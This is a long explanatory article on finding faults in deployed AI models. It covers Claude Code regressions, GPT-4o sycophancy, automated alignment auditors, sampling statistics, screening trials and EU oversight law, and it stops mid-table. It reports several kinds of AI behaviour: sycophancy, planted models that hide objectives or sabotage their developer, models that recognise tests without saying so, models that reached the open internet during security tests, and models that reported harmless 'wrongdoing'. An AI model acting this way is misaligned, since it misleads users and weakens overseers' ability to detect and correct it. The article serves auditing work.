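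In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100, to make it less wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines of the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

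Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says it could diagnose the problem because people sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

### Why the checks missed them

The seven faults fall roughly into three groups: faults that no check covered, faults that the checks were too coarse to catch, and faults where people saw a sign and went ahead anyway. This grouping is an inference from the companies' accounts, and some faults could fit more than one group.

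| Fault | Days before reversal began | Main reason it got through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | 4 | No evaluation for it, and OpenAI overruled its testers' unease |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 | No continuous evaluation of the live system |
| Stray characters | 8 | No test for them |
| Most probable token dropped | About 10 | Evaluations too coarse |
| Less reasoning by default | 34 | Anthropic saw a small loss and accepted it |
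| Reasoning deleted at every turn | 15 | No test caught the fault in idle sessions |
| Limits on answer length | 4 | Evaluations too narrow |

The human checks failed along with the automated ones. Human reviewers approved the change that deleted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, so their everyday use was a poor test of what customers had. At OpenAI, testers felt a vague unease, and managers had encouraging numbers to weigh against it.

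Whether a tester's hunch should stop a launch depends on how often testers feel uneasy about versions that turn out to be fine, which OpenAI doesn't report. A hunch is strong evidence if these false alarms are rare, but weak evidence if they happen before most launches. An organisation can find out by writing down each hunch before the launch and later recording whether it proved right, which gives the *p* for the stopping rule.

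We also can't use these cases to estimate a failure rate for automatic checks, because faults that a check catches before release don't lead to public apologies. The cases do show that several kinds of checks can all pass while users plainly see that something is wrong.

### Watching for anything unusual

Anomaly detection looks for items that differ from the rest, and drift detection looks for change over time. Neither needs a description of the fault. Software learns the usual range of some measurement and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. The insurer already compares the shares of claim types in its training data. It could also track the length of its summaries, the number of people each one names and how often handlers edit them.

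Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user outside Anthropic, did something similar. InfoQ reports that Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards making changes first. Laurenzo could measure this without knowing what Anthropic had altered, but the count did not identify the cause. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in Laurenzo's report.

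Somebody still has to choose the measurements. If the insurer's model swaps two passengers' injuries, the summary has the same length, names and amounts as a correct one, so none of the measurements above would change. Drift detection also can't find a fault that has been there since the first day, because the software has learned it as normal.

Someone must also decide how finely to divide the data, and this can matter more than the choice of measurement. Suppose a model gets 80% of test questions right on correctly configured servers and 60% on wrongly configured ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates *a* and *b*, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

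7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

questions. The table applies this to the shares of requests that Anthropic misrouted, with the invented success rates.

| Comparison | Success rates | Questions needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All requests before and after, 0.8% misrouted | 80% and 79.84% | About 980,000 |
| All requests before and after, 16% misrouted | 80% and 76.8% | About 2,600 |
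| Wrongly configured servers against the others | 80% and 60% | About 80 |

The fault is easy to find when servers are compared with each other, but it barely shows in the overall average. However, nobody knew beforehand that the server was the right thing to compare. An organisation that compares everything (servers, customers, languages, times of day) will get more false alarms. With 200 measurements a day and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 for each, it would get about 73 a year, and somebody would have to investigate them.

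### Releasing a change gradually

A gradual release gives a new version to a few users first, then to more in steps if nothing goes wrong. Its surest benefit is that an unforeseen fault harms fewer people. It also lets developers compare the old and new versions, because both are running at the same time on similar work.

The comparison can reveal a fault only if the fault affects something the organisation looks at. OpenAI's A/B test was a small release of this kind, and its results favoured the sycophantic model. Anthropic's practice of releasing to a small group first did not stop the server bugs either.

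Finding rare faults takes time as well as attention. If the insurer sends 100 summaries a day through a new model and one in 1,000 has a new kind of fault, the first will appear after about ten days on average, and someone still has to recognise it. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic promised to gradually roll out any change that might reduce Claude's intelligence, with "soak periods" in which the change stays at one stage for a while before going further. A soak period also allows time for slow faults to develop, such as a bug that appears only after an hour of idleness and so can't show up in a ten-minute trial.

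Complaints are harder to interpret when several versions are in use at the same time, as happened with the overlapping Claude Code changes. The insurer can remedy this by storing, with every summary, the versions of the model, instructions and software that produced it. When a handler complains, the insurer can then immediately see whether other complaints involve the same versions.

### Reports from users

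Users helped to reveal all three episodes, and they were decisive in both of Anthropic's. They far outnumber any test team, bring problems that nobody would invent for a test, and know what they wanted. Anthropic measured a small loss from reduced reasoning in its tests and treated it as acceptable, and only customers could establish that they disagreed.

Their reports are slow and noisy, though. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March, and the last fault ended on 20 April. A user who writes only that the model "got worse" could be describing any of several faults, or none. A general satisfaction survey will help the insurer less than a report button that attaches the summary, the claim file and the version, with the handler's permission where privacy rules require it.

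People also don't report faults that please them. Many users gave sycophantic answers a thumbs-up, and a claims handler is unlikely to complain about a summary that makes a case look simpler than it is. The error may harm someone else, such as a claimant who never sees the summary.

Faults that no check was written for become harder to find as an organisation removes people from the process. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who says a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation, but in an automated pipeline may stay hidden until three tasks later. If software reads the insurer's summaries and pays the claims, no handler will notice that the summaries have become odd. The people who used the outputs may have been doing some of the company's inspection without being assigned to it, and automating their work removes that inspection too.

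### People who go looking

An organisation can ask people to explore a system without a fixed list of faults, instead of waiting for complaints. OpenAI's expert testers did this when they talked to GPT-4o. At the insurer, an experienced handler might spend a day giving the model unusual files, such as a crash involving two passengers with the same name or a claim somebody withdrew and then resubmitted. The handler can follow up an odd answer immediately, which someone working through a queue of routine summaries rarely has time to do.

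It is hard to tell how good people are at finding faults that no check was written for, because nobody knows how many faults there are. Researchers get around this by planting one. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scores models' answers, then asked teams who did not know its objective to investigate. These exercises are expensive, and people can't repeat one once they know the answer.

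Of the methods here, open-ended testing by people can find the widest range of faults but checks the fewest outputs. It depends on the imagination and time of a few people. That time could reasonably be concentrated on new versions and unfamiliar uses, where a list of known faults is least likely to be complete.

### Models that audit other models

Anthropic released an open-source tool called Petri in October 2025 to automate some of this exploration. A researcher writes seed instructions, each describing a situation or behaviour to explore. An auditor model then makes a plan, invents the setting, simulates users and software tools, and holds a long conversation with the model under test. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores each conversation for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and people read the most worrying conversations.

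The conversations are open-ended, but they start from situations that someone thought of. Petri's first release had 111 of these seeds, which Anthropic considered too few to explore many unusual cases. Even so, the runs produced surprises, including some models trying to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for. In follow-up tests, they sometimes did so even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

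Researchers have tested these auditors several times by planting faults for them to find. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A different agent succeeded only 13% of the time on the hidden-objective exercise that Anthropic had earlier given to human teams, partly because it tended to fix on an early theory. When researchers ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

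*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and extra training not to admit to it. An investigating agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time when it could only converse with the models, and just over 50% of the time with the best tools. The scoring was generous, since the agent could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right. An organisation using such an agent on a real model would have to work out which guess, if any, was right.

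The agents did well on behaviours that appeared in nearly every conversation, such as flattery, but much worse on behaviours that depended on context. One model gave glowing feedback only to people who said they worked at Anthropic, so an auditor that never claimed to work there saw nothing unusual. The tool that solved this case had the model write messages in the style of its users. Some of those messages mentioned Anthropic, and the behaviour appeared when the auditor sent them back to the model.

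Useful evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents underused good tools, followed false leads, or saw the planted behaviour and took it for an accident. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness. The researchers trained three models to undermine Anthropic's work without hiding it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. The automatic audit produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

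The transcripts contained the evidence, but averaging hid it. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 0.9 for sabotage and the rest score 0.2, the average is 0.207, too close to a harmless model's 0.2 for anyone to notice. The harmless models in this test behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the averages harder to interpret than usual. The company thinks the audit would have flagged all three without help if it had compared them with its released model. Even so, reading the worst cases as well as the average takes little extra work, and the insurer can do the same with its judge's scores.

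Success with planted faults may not carry over to natural ones, because researchers plant faults they can describe, and natural faults may be vaguer or odder. The auditor may also share blind spots with the model it is testing. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what automated auditors elicit can depend on the context they receive.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 seeds, more realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor. The last two changes together reduced how often Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47%. But they also made the temptations planted in the scenarios so inconspicuous that some models missed them, so a low score could mean either that the model had resisted a temptation or that it had never noticed one. Anthropic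 has since added an option to run Petri with a model's real instructions and surrounding software, and has handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

Some newer methods don't require the auditor to find the right question to ask the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) gives a model a little extra training on a small, fixed set of examples, which can bring out a planted behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method worked in controlled settings, but the researchers have yet to compare it properly with other auditing methods.

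### Translating a model's internal activity

All of these methods rely on what a model writes or does. A model also computes activations, which are lists of numbers that carry information from one stage of its calculation to the next. These may contain signs of a problem that does not appear in the output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn activations into sentences. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original. The method suits unanticipated faults because nobody has to specify in advance what the descriptions should mention. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model believed it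 was being tested but didn't say so.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they confirmed their main cases by other methods. A team without time to do this could easily mistake a plausible description for a true one.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic is moving quickly anyway on monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people and software that read only the text may catch fewer problems. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors.

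Monitors of this kind might reveal that a model is pursuing an unstated goal. They would probably do little to help the injured passenger, because the insurer's model has misread the seating plan rather than concealed anything. Even a perfect translation of its activity would still name Mr Lee.

### Making each fault into a check

The last step of jidoka is to prevent a recurrence. In these episodes, that often meant adding a new check, such as OpenAI's evaluations for sycophancy and Anthropic's test for unexpected characters.

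The compiler bug shows what can happen when a team stops at the immediate fix. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their software occasionally dropped a token, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then reached users. A test that failed whenever the most probable token disappeared, run under varied conditions with the workaround off, might have revealed the bug earlier.

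The insurer can handle each new fault the same way. When a handler finds an injury attributed to the wrong passenger, someone corrects the summary and keeps the original as a test case. The team then writes a check and confirms that it flags the original. It should also test the check on a few variations, such as a mix-up between a driver and a passenger, because a rule that catches only a mix-up between Mr Lee and Mr Shah is of little use. Finally, the team can run the check on a few hundred good summaries to see how many false alarms it raises.

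The new check can then run on old outputs. Anthropic did this in 2026 after finding that its models had reached the open internet during security tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company searched about 481 million past transcripts and found four such cases, including one from January that it didn't discover until August. No check for it existed at the time, but Anthropic still had the transcript. An insurer that deletes its summaries after a month can't run new checks on older ones.

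Removing the cause of a fault is sometimes better than adding a check for it. Anthropic replaced the approximate calculation behind the compiler bug with an exact one that was slightly less efficient. At the insurer, a claim form that records where each person sat might prevent more errors than a judge that looks for swapped passengers afterwards. Every check brings its own false alarms and needs maintenance, so a team that only adds checks will end up with a long list of them whose alarms nobody wants to answer.

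A growing list of checks mainly protects against repeats of past faults. In September 2025, Anthropic committed to more sensitive evaluations and to running them on the live system. The faults of spring 2026 came from a default setting, a change meant to make idle sessions quicker and cheaper to resume, and a line of instructions. None of these had played a part in the earlier bugs, which were server faults.

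Suppose 40 faulty summaries reach the insurer's customers in a year, 28 of kinds it had seen before and 12 of new kinds. The insurer then builds checks that catch 90% of faults of the familiar kinds but none of the new kinds. If the next year brings another 28 faults of familiar kinds and 12 of kinds nobody has seen, about 15 will reach customers. The total will have fallen by more than 60%, but new kinds will make up about 80% of it. The insurer should therefore count faults of new kinds separately, because the falling total is almost no help in predicting how many more of them will appear.

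## Estimating missed faults and deciding how much human inspection to keep

Complaints cover only the faults that somebody noticed. To decide how many summaries people should still read, the insurer also needs to estimate how many faults passed its checks and went unnoticed.

### What a clean sample supports

The simplest estimate comes from an audit sample, a random sample of items that passed the automatic checks, which people then inspect closely. Suppose auditors read *n* passed summaries and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all passed summaries were faulty, the chance of drawing *n* good ones in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the fault rate of about

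3/*n*.

A sample of 300 with no faults found therefore supports the claim that the fault rate is below 1%. Even a rate that low can mean many faults when the number of outputs is large. The table assumes that reading a summary closely takes five minutes.

| Clean summaries in the sample | Upper bound on the fault rate | Faults this allows in a million | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 25 hours |
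| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 2,500 hours |

The bound is the highest fault rate that fits the evidence, and the true rate may be much lower. In the example of 1,000 outputs, about 0.2% of passed summaries were faulty. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no faulty summaries a little over half the time. At 0.8%, it would still contain none about 9% of the time. If the auditors find one fault in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

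Auditors miss faults too. If they catch 80% of faults, the bound becomes 3/(0.8*n*), or 1.25% for 300 clean summaries. The insurer can measure the auditors' catch rate by planting faults in the sample, as it does with its ordinary reviewers.

A bound for all summaries gives little information about small groups. If only three of the 300 were handwritten files, the bound for handwritten files alone would be 63%. An insurer worried about handwriting should draw a separate sample of those files.

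Sampling is also a poor way to remove rare faults. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, describes a factory that has received a million parts from one supplier, three of them defective. The next delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects. The factory would have to inspect 260 of those parts to raise that chance to 99.7%, and 760 to raise it to 99.9%. The post instead recommends building simple checks into the production of every part, which is close to jidoka. An audit sample is more useful for measuring the fault rate and noticing when it changes.

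### Correcting the share that a check flags

An automatic check examines every output, so it's tempting to treat the share it flags as the fault rate. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the check flagged 6.7% of the summaries but only 2% were faulty. If the insurer knows the check's error rates, it can work backwards. Let *c* be the catch rate and *g* the share of good items that the check passes. Then

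fault rate = (share flagged + *g* − 1) / (*c* + *g* − 1).

With the example's figures, this gives

(0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, or 2%.

The numerator subtracts the 5% of summaries that the check would flag even if every summary were good. The denominator is the chance of flagging a faulty summary minus the chance of flagging a good one. Since the check misses 10% of faults, the estimate implies that 0.2% of all summaries are faulty but not flagged.

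Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. In its example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that is right half the time would score 60% with this judge, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so a real gap of 40 points would appear as 24.

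People measure the judge's error rates by labelling a sample of outputs, so those rates are uncertain too. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labelled answers, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of others. They suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten right answers and ten wrong ones, then labelling more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty.

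When faults are rare, good items contribute most. The insurer's estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, as these figures for the same 6.7% of flags show.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated fault rate |
| --- | --- |
| 4% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 0.8% |

To estimate the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, the insurer would need to run the check on about 1,800 summaries that people had confirmed as good. With a false-alarm rate of 7%, the formula gives a negative fault rate, which is a clear sign that one of the inputs is wrong.

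### Why last year's error rates may not apply

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when it fails. The denominator, *c* + *g* − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and faulty items equally often. As it approaches 0, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the estimate.

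A team may also measure a judge's error rates on one model's outputs and reuse them for another model, which saves a lot of labelling. Fiedler tested this on exam questions answered by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, a judge from the Gemma family had a quality of 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's, so reuse was reasonable. In biology, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. A judge from another company, Mistral, showed a similar gap in biology, so the Gemma judge's relation to one of the models probably doesn't fully explain it. In one comparison that used shared error rates, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

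Something similar could happen when the insurer upgrades its summarising model. Suppose 2% of summaries are still faulty after the upgrade, but the faults are subtler and the check catches only 60% of them. It then flags 6.1% of summaries instead of 6.7%. With the check's old error rates, the formula gives a fault rate of 1.3%, so the insurer would wrongly conclude that the upgrade had removed a third of the faults.

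A method called prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed error rates. People label a random sample of the new model's outputs, and the estimate is

fault rate in the sample + *λ* × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample),

where *λ* is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find that 3% of 500 sampled summaries are faulty, and the check flags 9% of the sample but only 6.7% of all summaries. The sample probably contains more than its share of bad summaries. With *λ* at 0.27, a suitable value for the insurer's check, the estimate falls from 3% to 2.4%. In Fiedler's simulations, this method remained reliable when the judge was much better at marking one model than the other. The price is a new set of human labels for every model.

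### Counting unseen faults from two reviewers' overlap

Two people who read the same summaries can estimate how many faults neither of them found. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If that reviewer finds half of all faults, then the 30 must be half of the total, which makes about 60:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

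Together they found 50 different faults, so about 10 remain unseen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from 50 to about 70, even if chance is the only source of error.

The method assumes that a fault found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. The reviewers therefore have to work separately, but even then the assumption often fails because they tend to miss the same faults. If the batch contained another 40 faults that neither reviewer could detect, the counts of 40, 30 and 20 would be the same, but the true total would be 100, and 50 faults would remain unseen instead of 10.

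The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on amounts and another on injuries, they will find few faults in common, even if together they find nearly all of them. The insurer can partly correct for this by making a separate estimate for each kind of fault.

An automatic check can serve as one of the reviewers once people have removed its false alarms. A check and a person probably miss fewer of the same faults than two people do, which makes the estimate more trustworthy, although a model judge can still miss many of the same kinds of fault as a human reader.

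### Faults that auditors would not recognise

None of these methods counts faults that the auditors would not recognise. Suppose the insurer's scanning software drops the last page of long claim files. The page never reaches the summarising model or the auditor, so a summary that omits its contents looks perfect. The audit finds no faults in the sample, two reviewers agree, and the judge scores well against their labels. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat people's verdicts as the truth.

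The insurer would learn about the missing pages only from evidence other than a comparison of summaries with files, such as a claimant's appeal or an unexpected repair bill. It could follow a few hundred claims through to settlement and look for payments that turned out to be wrong. This takes months and finds only faults that have visible consequences, but it doesn't depend on an auditor knowing what to look for.

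### Deming's rule

Once the insurer has estimated the fault rate, it can work out whether inspection is worth the cost. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule for this that W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, gave in *Out of the Crisis*. Under the rule, the insurer divides the cost of inspecting one item by the cost of letting a faulty one through. It then inspects every item if the fault rate is above the result and none if it is below.

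Suppose reading a summary costs $2 and a missed fault costs $500. The threshold is 2/500, or 0.4%. That assumes a perfect reader. If readers catch 80% of faults, each reading prevents less loss, and the threshold rises to

2 / (0.8 × 500) = 0.5%.

The rule is another form of the stopping rule for training runs, since both compare the cost of acting with the expected loss from doing nothing. Under this rule, people read either every summary or none, because each has the same chance of being faulty, so if reading one is worth $2, reading the next is too. These are the average costs for 1,000 summaries, including losses from faults that readers miss.

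| Fault rate | Read none | Read half | Read all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | $1,000 | $1,600 | $2,200 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |

Deming used the rule to show that a television maker was wasting money. The company tested every integrated circuit at $0.30 each, although only 0.015% were faulty and repairing a television with a bad one cost $30. The threshold was 1%, far above the fault rate. With 60 circuits in each television, the tests wasted $17.76 per television. In another of Deming's examples, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake that was missed at that stage cost $500 to correct. The fault rate of 0.1% was above the threshold of 0.05%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

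An automatic check makes Deming's rule more useful because it divides the summaries into two groups with very different fault rates, and the rule can be applied to each group separately. In the example of 1,000 outputs, 27% of flagged summaries were faulty, far above the 0.5% threshold, so people should read all of them. About 0.2% of passed summaries were faulty, which is below the threshold, so people should read none of those.

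### A fault rate that moves

Deming's rule assumes that the fault rate is known and stable. Papadakis, who supervised work on inspection technology in manufacturing, noted in 1985 that the rule requires continuous monitoring with control charts, which plot a measurement over time and show when it leaves its usual range. The rule also requires that no batches come from a period when the process was out of control.

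An average can hide such a period. Suppose the insurer produces 100 summaries a day, and the fault rate is 6% on one day of a 30-day month and 0% on the rest. The average is 0.2%, so under the rule, the insurer would read none of them. But on the bad day, the six faulty summaries would cost $3,000, and reading all 100 would cost $200 and prevent $2,400 of that loss. AI systems are prone to sudden changes like this, such as those caused by Anthropic's server bugs.

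SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. The audit sample is therefore compatible with Deming's rule. Its purpose is to check whether the fault rate on which the decision depends is still correct, not to catch faults, which it does badly.

Some processes never become stable enough for inspection to stop. Papadakis analysed several manufacturing cases and found that companies saved money by inspecting everything when the rule called for it. Deming aimed to improve processes until they no longer needed inspection, but in several of these cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. An AI team that changes its model every few weeks may also need full inspection for as long as the changes continue.

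### Faults that are rare but severe

The rule also requires a figure for the cost of a miss. Michel Baudin's blog calls the formula logical but points out that most of this cost is damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. In the insurer's case, a miss may also cost a claimant money if they receive too little and never find out why.

An average cost works poorly when a few faults are far worse than the rest. Suppose one kind of fault in a summary would cost the insurer $5 million. Reading every summary for $2 is clearly worthwhile if one in 100,000 has this fault, because the expected loss is $50 per summary, but not if one in 10 million has it, because the expected loss is then $0.50. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take a sample of 300,000 summaries with no such fault. Few organisations will ever have that evidence, so the rule's answer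 depends almost entirely on a guess about the fault rate.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so someone who reads every summary may well approve a catastrophic one after thousands of good ones. The insurer would do better to work out what could make a summary so costly and treat those claims separately. It could have a person work from the original file on every claim above $100,000, however good the summary seems. If 1% of claims are that large, this adds only ten careful readings per 1,000 summaries.

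### A trial that removed the second reader

Breast screening is the best-tested example of replacing some human inspection with AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-ray images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

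Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI arm worked:

1. Software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists had instructions to read the images first and then turn the marks on.
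4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

If the software failed to analyse an examination, the woman got the usual double reading, so a breakdown led to more human inspection.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
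| Meetings about difficult cases | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial removed only the second reading, and did so for most women, since only 7.2% of examinations scored 10. At least one radiologist still read every woman's images, radiologists made every decision to recall, and the number of meetings did not fall. The 44.2% drop in readings therefore means that the average fell from about two readings per woman to slightly more than one.

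The radiologists' judgment still mattered. The software marked about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Automatically recalling the whole group would have sent about 400 more women for tests.

The cancers found between screenings are especially good evidence because they come to light through symptoms or some other route to diagnosis, without anyone having to recognise a miss in the images. Their rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but does not establish a reduction.

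The higher catch rate also needs careful interpretation because it is the share of known cancers that screening found. The rates per 1,000 imply about 82 cancers between screenings in the AI arm and 93 in the other. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the increase was mainly in small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, so it is likelier that most of the extra cancers were ones that matter, detected earlier.

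We can't tell how much of the benefit came from sending risky images to two readers and how much from the marks or the risk scores. The researchers showed radiologists the scores so that they would look harder where cancer was more common and raise fewer false alarms where it was rare. This is a sensible way to counter the low-prevalence effect, but it means the trial tested the sorting, marks and scores together, with one AI product and mostly very experienced radiologists. An organisation that copied only the sorting might get different results.

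### How much further screening could go

The insurer is considering a more drastic change, because each summary has only one reader and it wants to remove that reader from most summaries. The study *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives some idea of the effect. Its sample of past examinations included 1,254 cancers, and an AI system gave 79.9% of them the top score. If radiologists had read only the examinations with the top score, they would not have read the examinations containing the other 252 cancers.

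The comparison with double reading is closer than that number suggests. Radiologists had found 949 of the cancers at screening, and 69 of those had an AI score below the top, so reading only the top-scoring images would have missed them. But 122 of the 305 cancers found between screenings had the top score. Radiologists had passed those images, and an AI warning might have helped them find some of these cancers. Nobody can tell how many from old images, and the researchers had chosen a sample with far more cancers than ordinary screening.

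Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI both as a replacement for one of two radiologists and alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, neither arrangement fell short of two radiologists in cancers found by more than the study's margin. AI alone found 2% fewer, with a 95% interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. However, the AI worked alone only in the first reading. Examinations it scored above a threshold went to a meeting of two radiologists, who could see the AI's information, according to Hernström and colleagues. This design is close to inspecting only flagged items, and its results are the best evidence here that such inspection can work. Getting that evidence required a study of more than 55,000 women and an AI that could be compared with two radiologists on the same images.

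### What the law requires

The law may require some human oversight however few faults the automatic checks are estimated to miss. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those for uses listed in its Annex III. The text in DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act* requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while in use.

Article 14 does not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment, now in force, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The start date for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law is 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment itself, attributes the delay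 to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't generally require someone to read every output, so an organisation could plausibly comply by having people read flagged items and an audit sample, provided that they could also intervene. The exception is for certain biometric identifications, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from this rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

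Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties, as do those that build them. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Assigning a reviewer who can't hold a summary back, or whose manager expects them to review one every 20 seconds, would probably not meet this requirement.

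The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* gives reasons to doubt that the Act's clause on automation bias will achieve much. It argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. The trial with doctors trained in AI supports this doubt, because they still did worse when given wrong suggestions.

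Annex III, as adopted in 2024, includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. A tool that only summarises motor claims probably falls outside it. The insurer should still get legal advice before it reduces inspection, because the tool's summaries can gradually come to determine decisions if handlers stop opening the file.

### Choosing what people still read

The insurer has four basic choices, and each needs different evidence.

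| People read | Suitable when | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every output | Faults are common, very costly or poorly understood | Readers' catch rate, high enough to justify the cost |
| Only flagged outputs | The check separates good from faulty well | The check's catch rate for each kind of fault, and the fault rate among passed outputs |
| Only a random sample | Faults are rare, stable and not severe | A low upper bound from past samples, and records that show no sudden changes |
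| None | An exact check covers everything that matters, or any fault is cheap and easy to reverse | A specification that people have verified, or a reliable limit on the harm |

Few AI outputs meet the conditions in the last row. A formal proof meets them once people have read the statement and definitions, but a claim summary doesn't.

Combining the second and third choices looks best for the insurer. The next table uses the earlier figures: 20 faults in 1,000 summaries, readers who catch 80% of faults, $2 per reading and $500 per missed fault.

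| People read | Summaries read | Faults that get through | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
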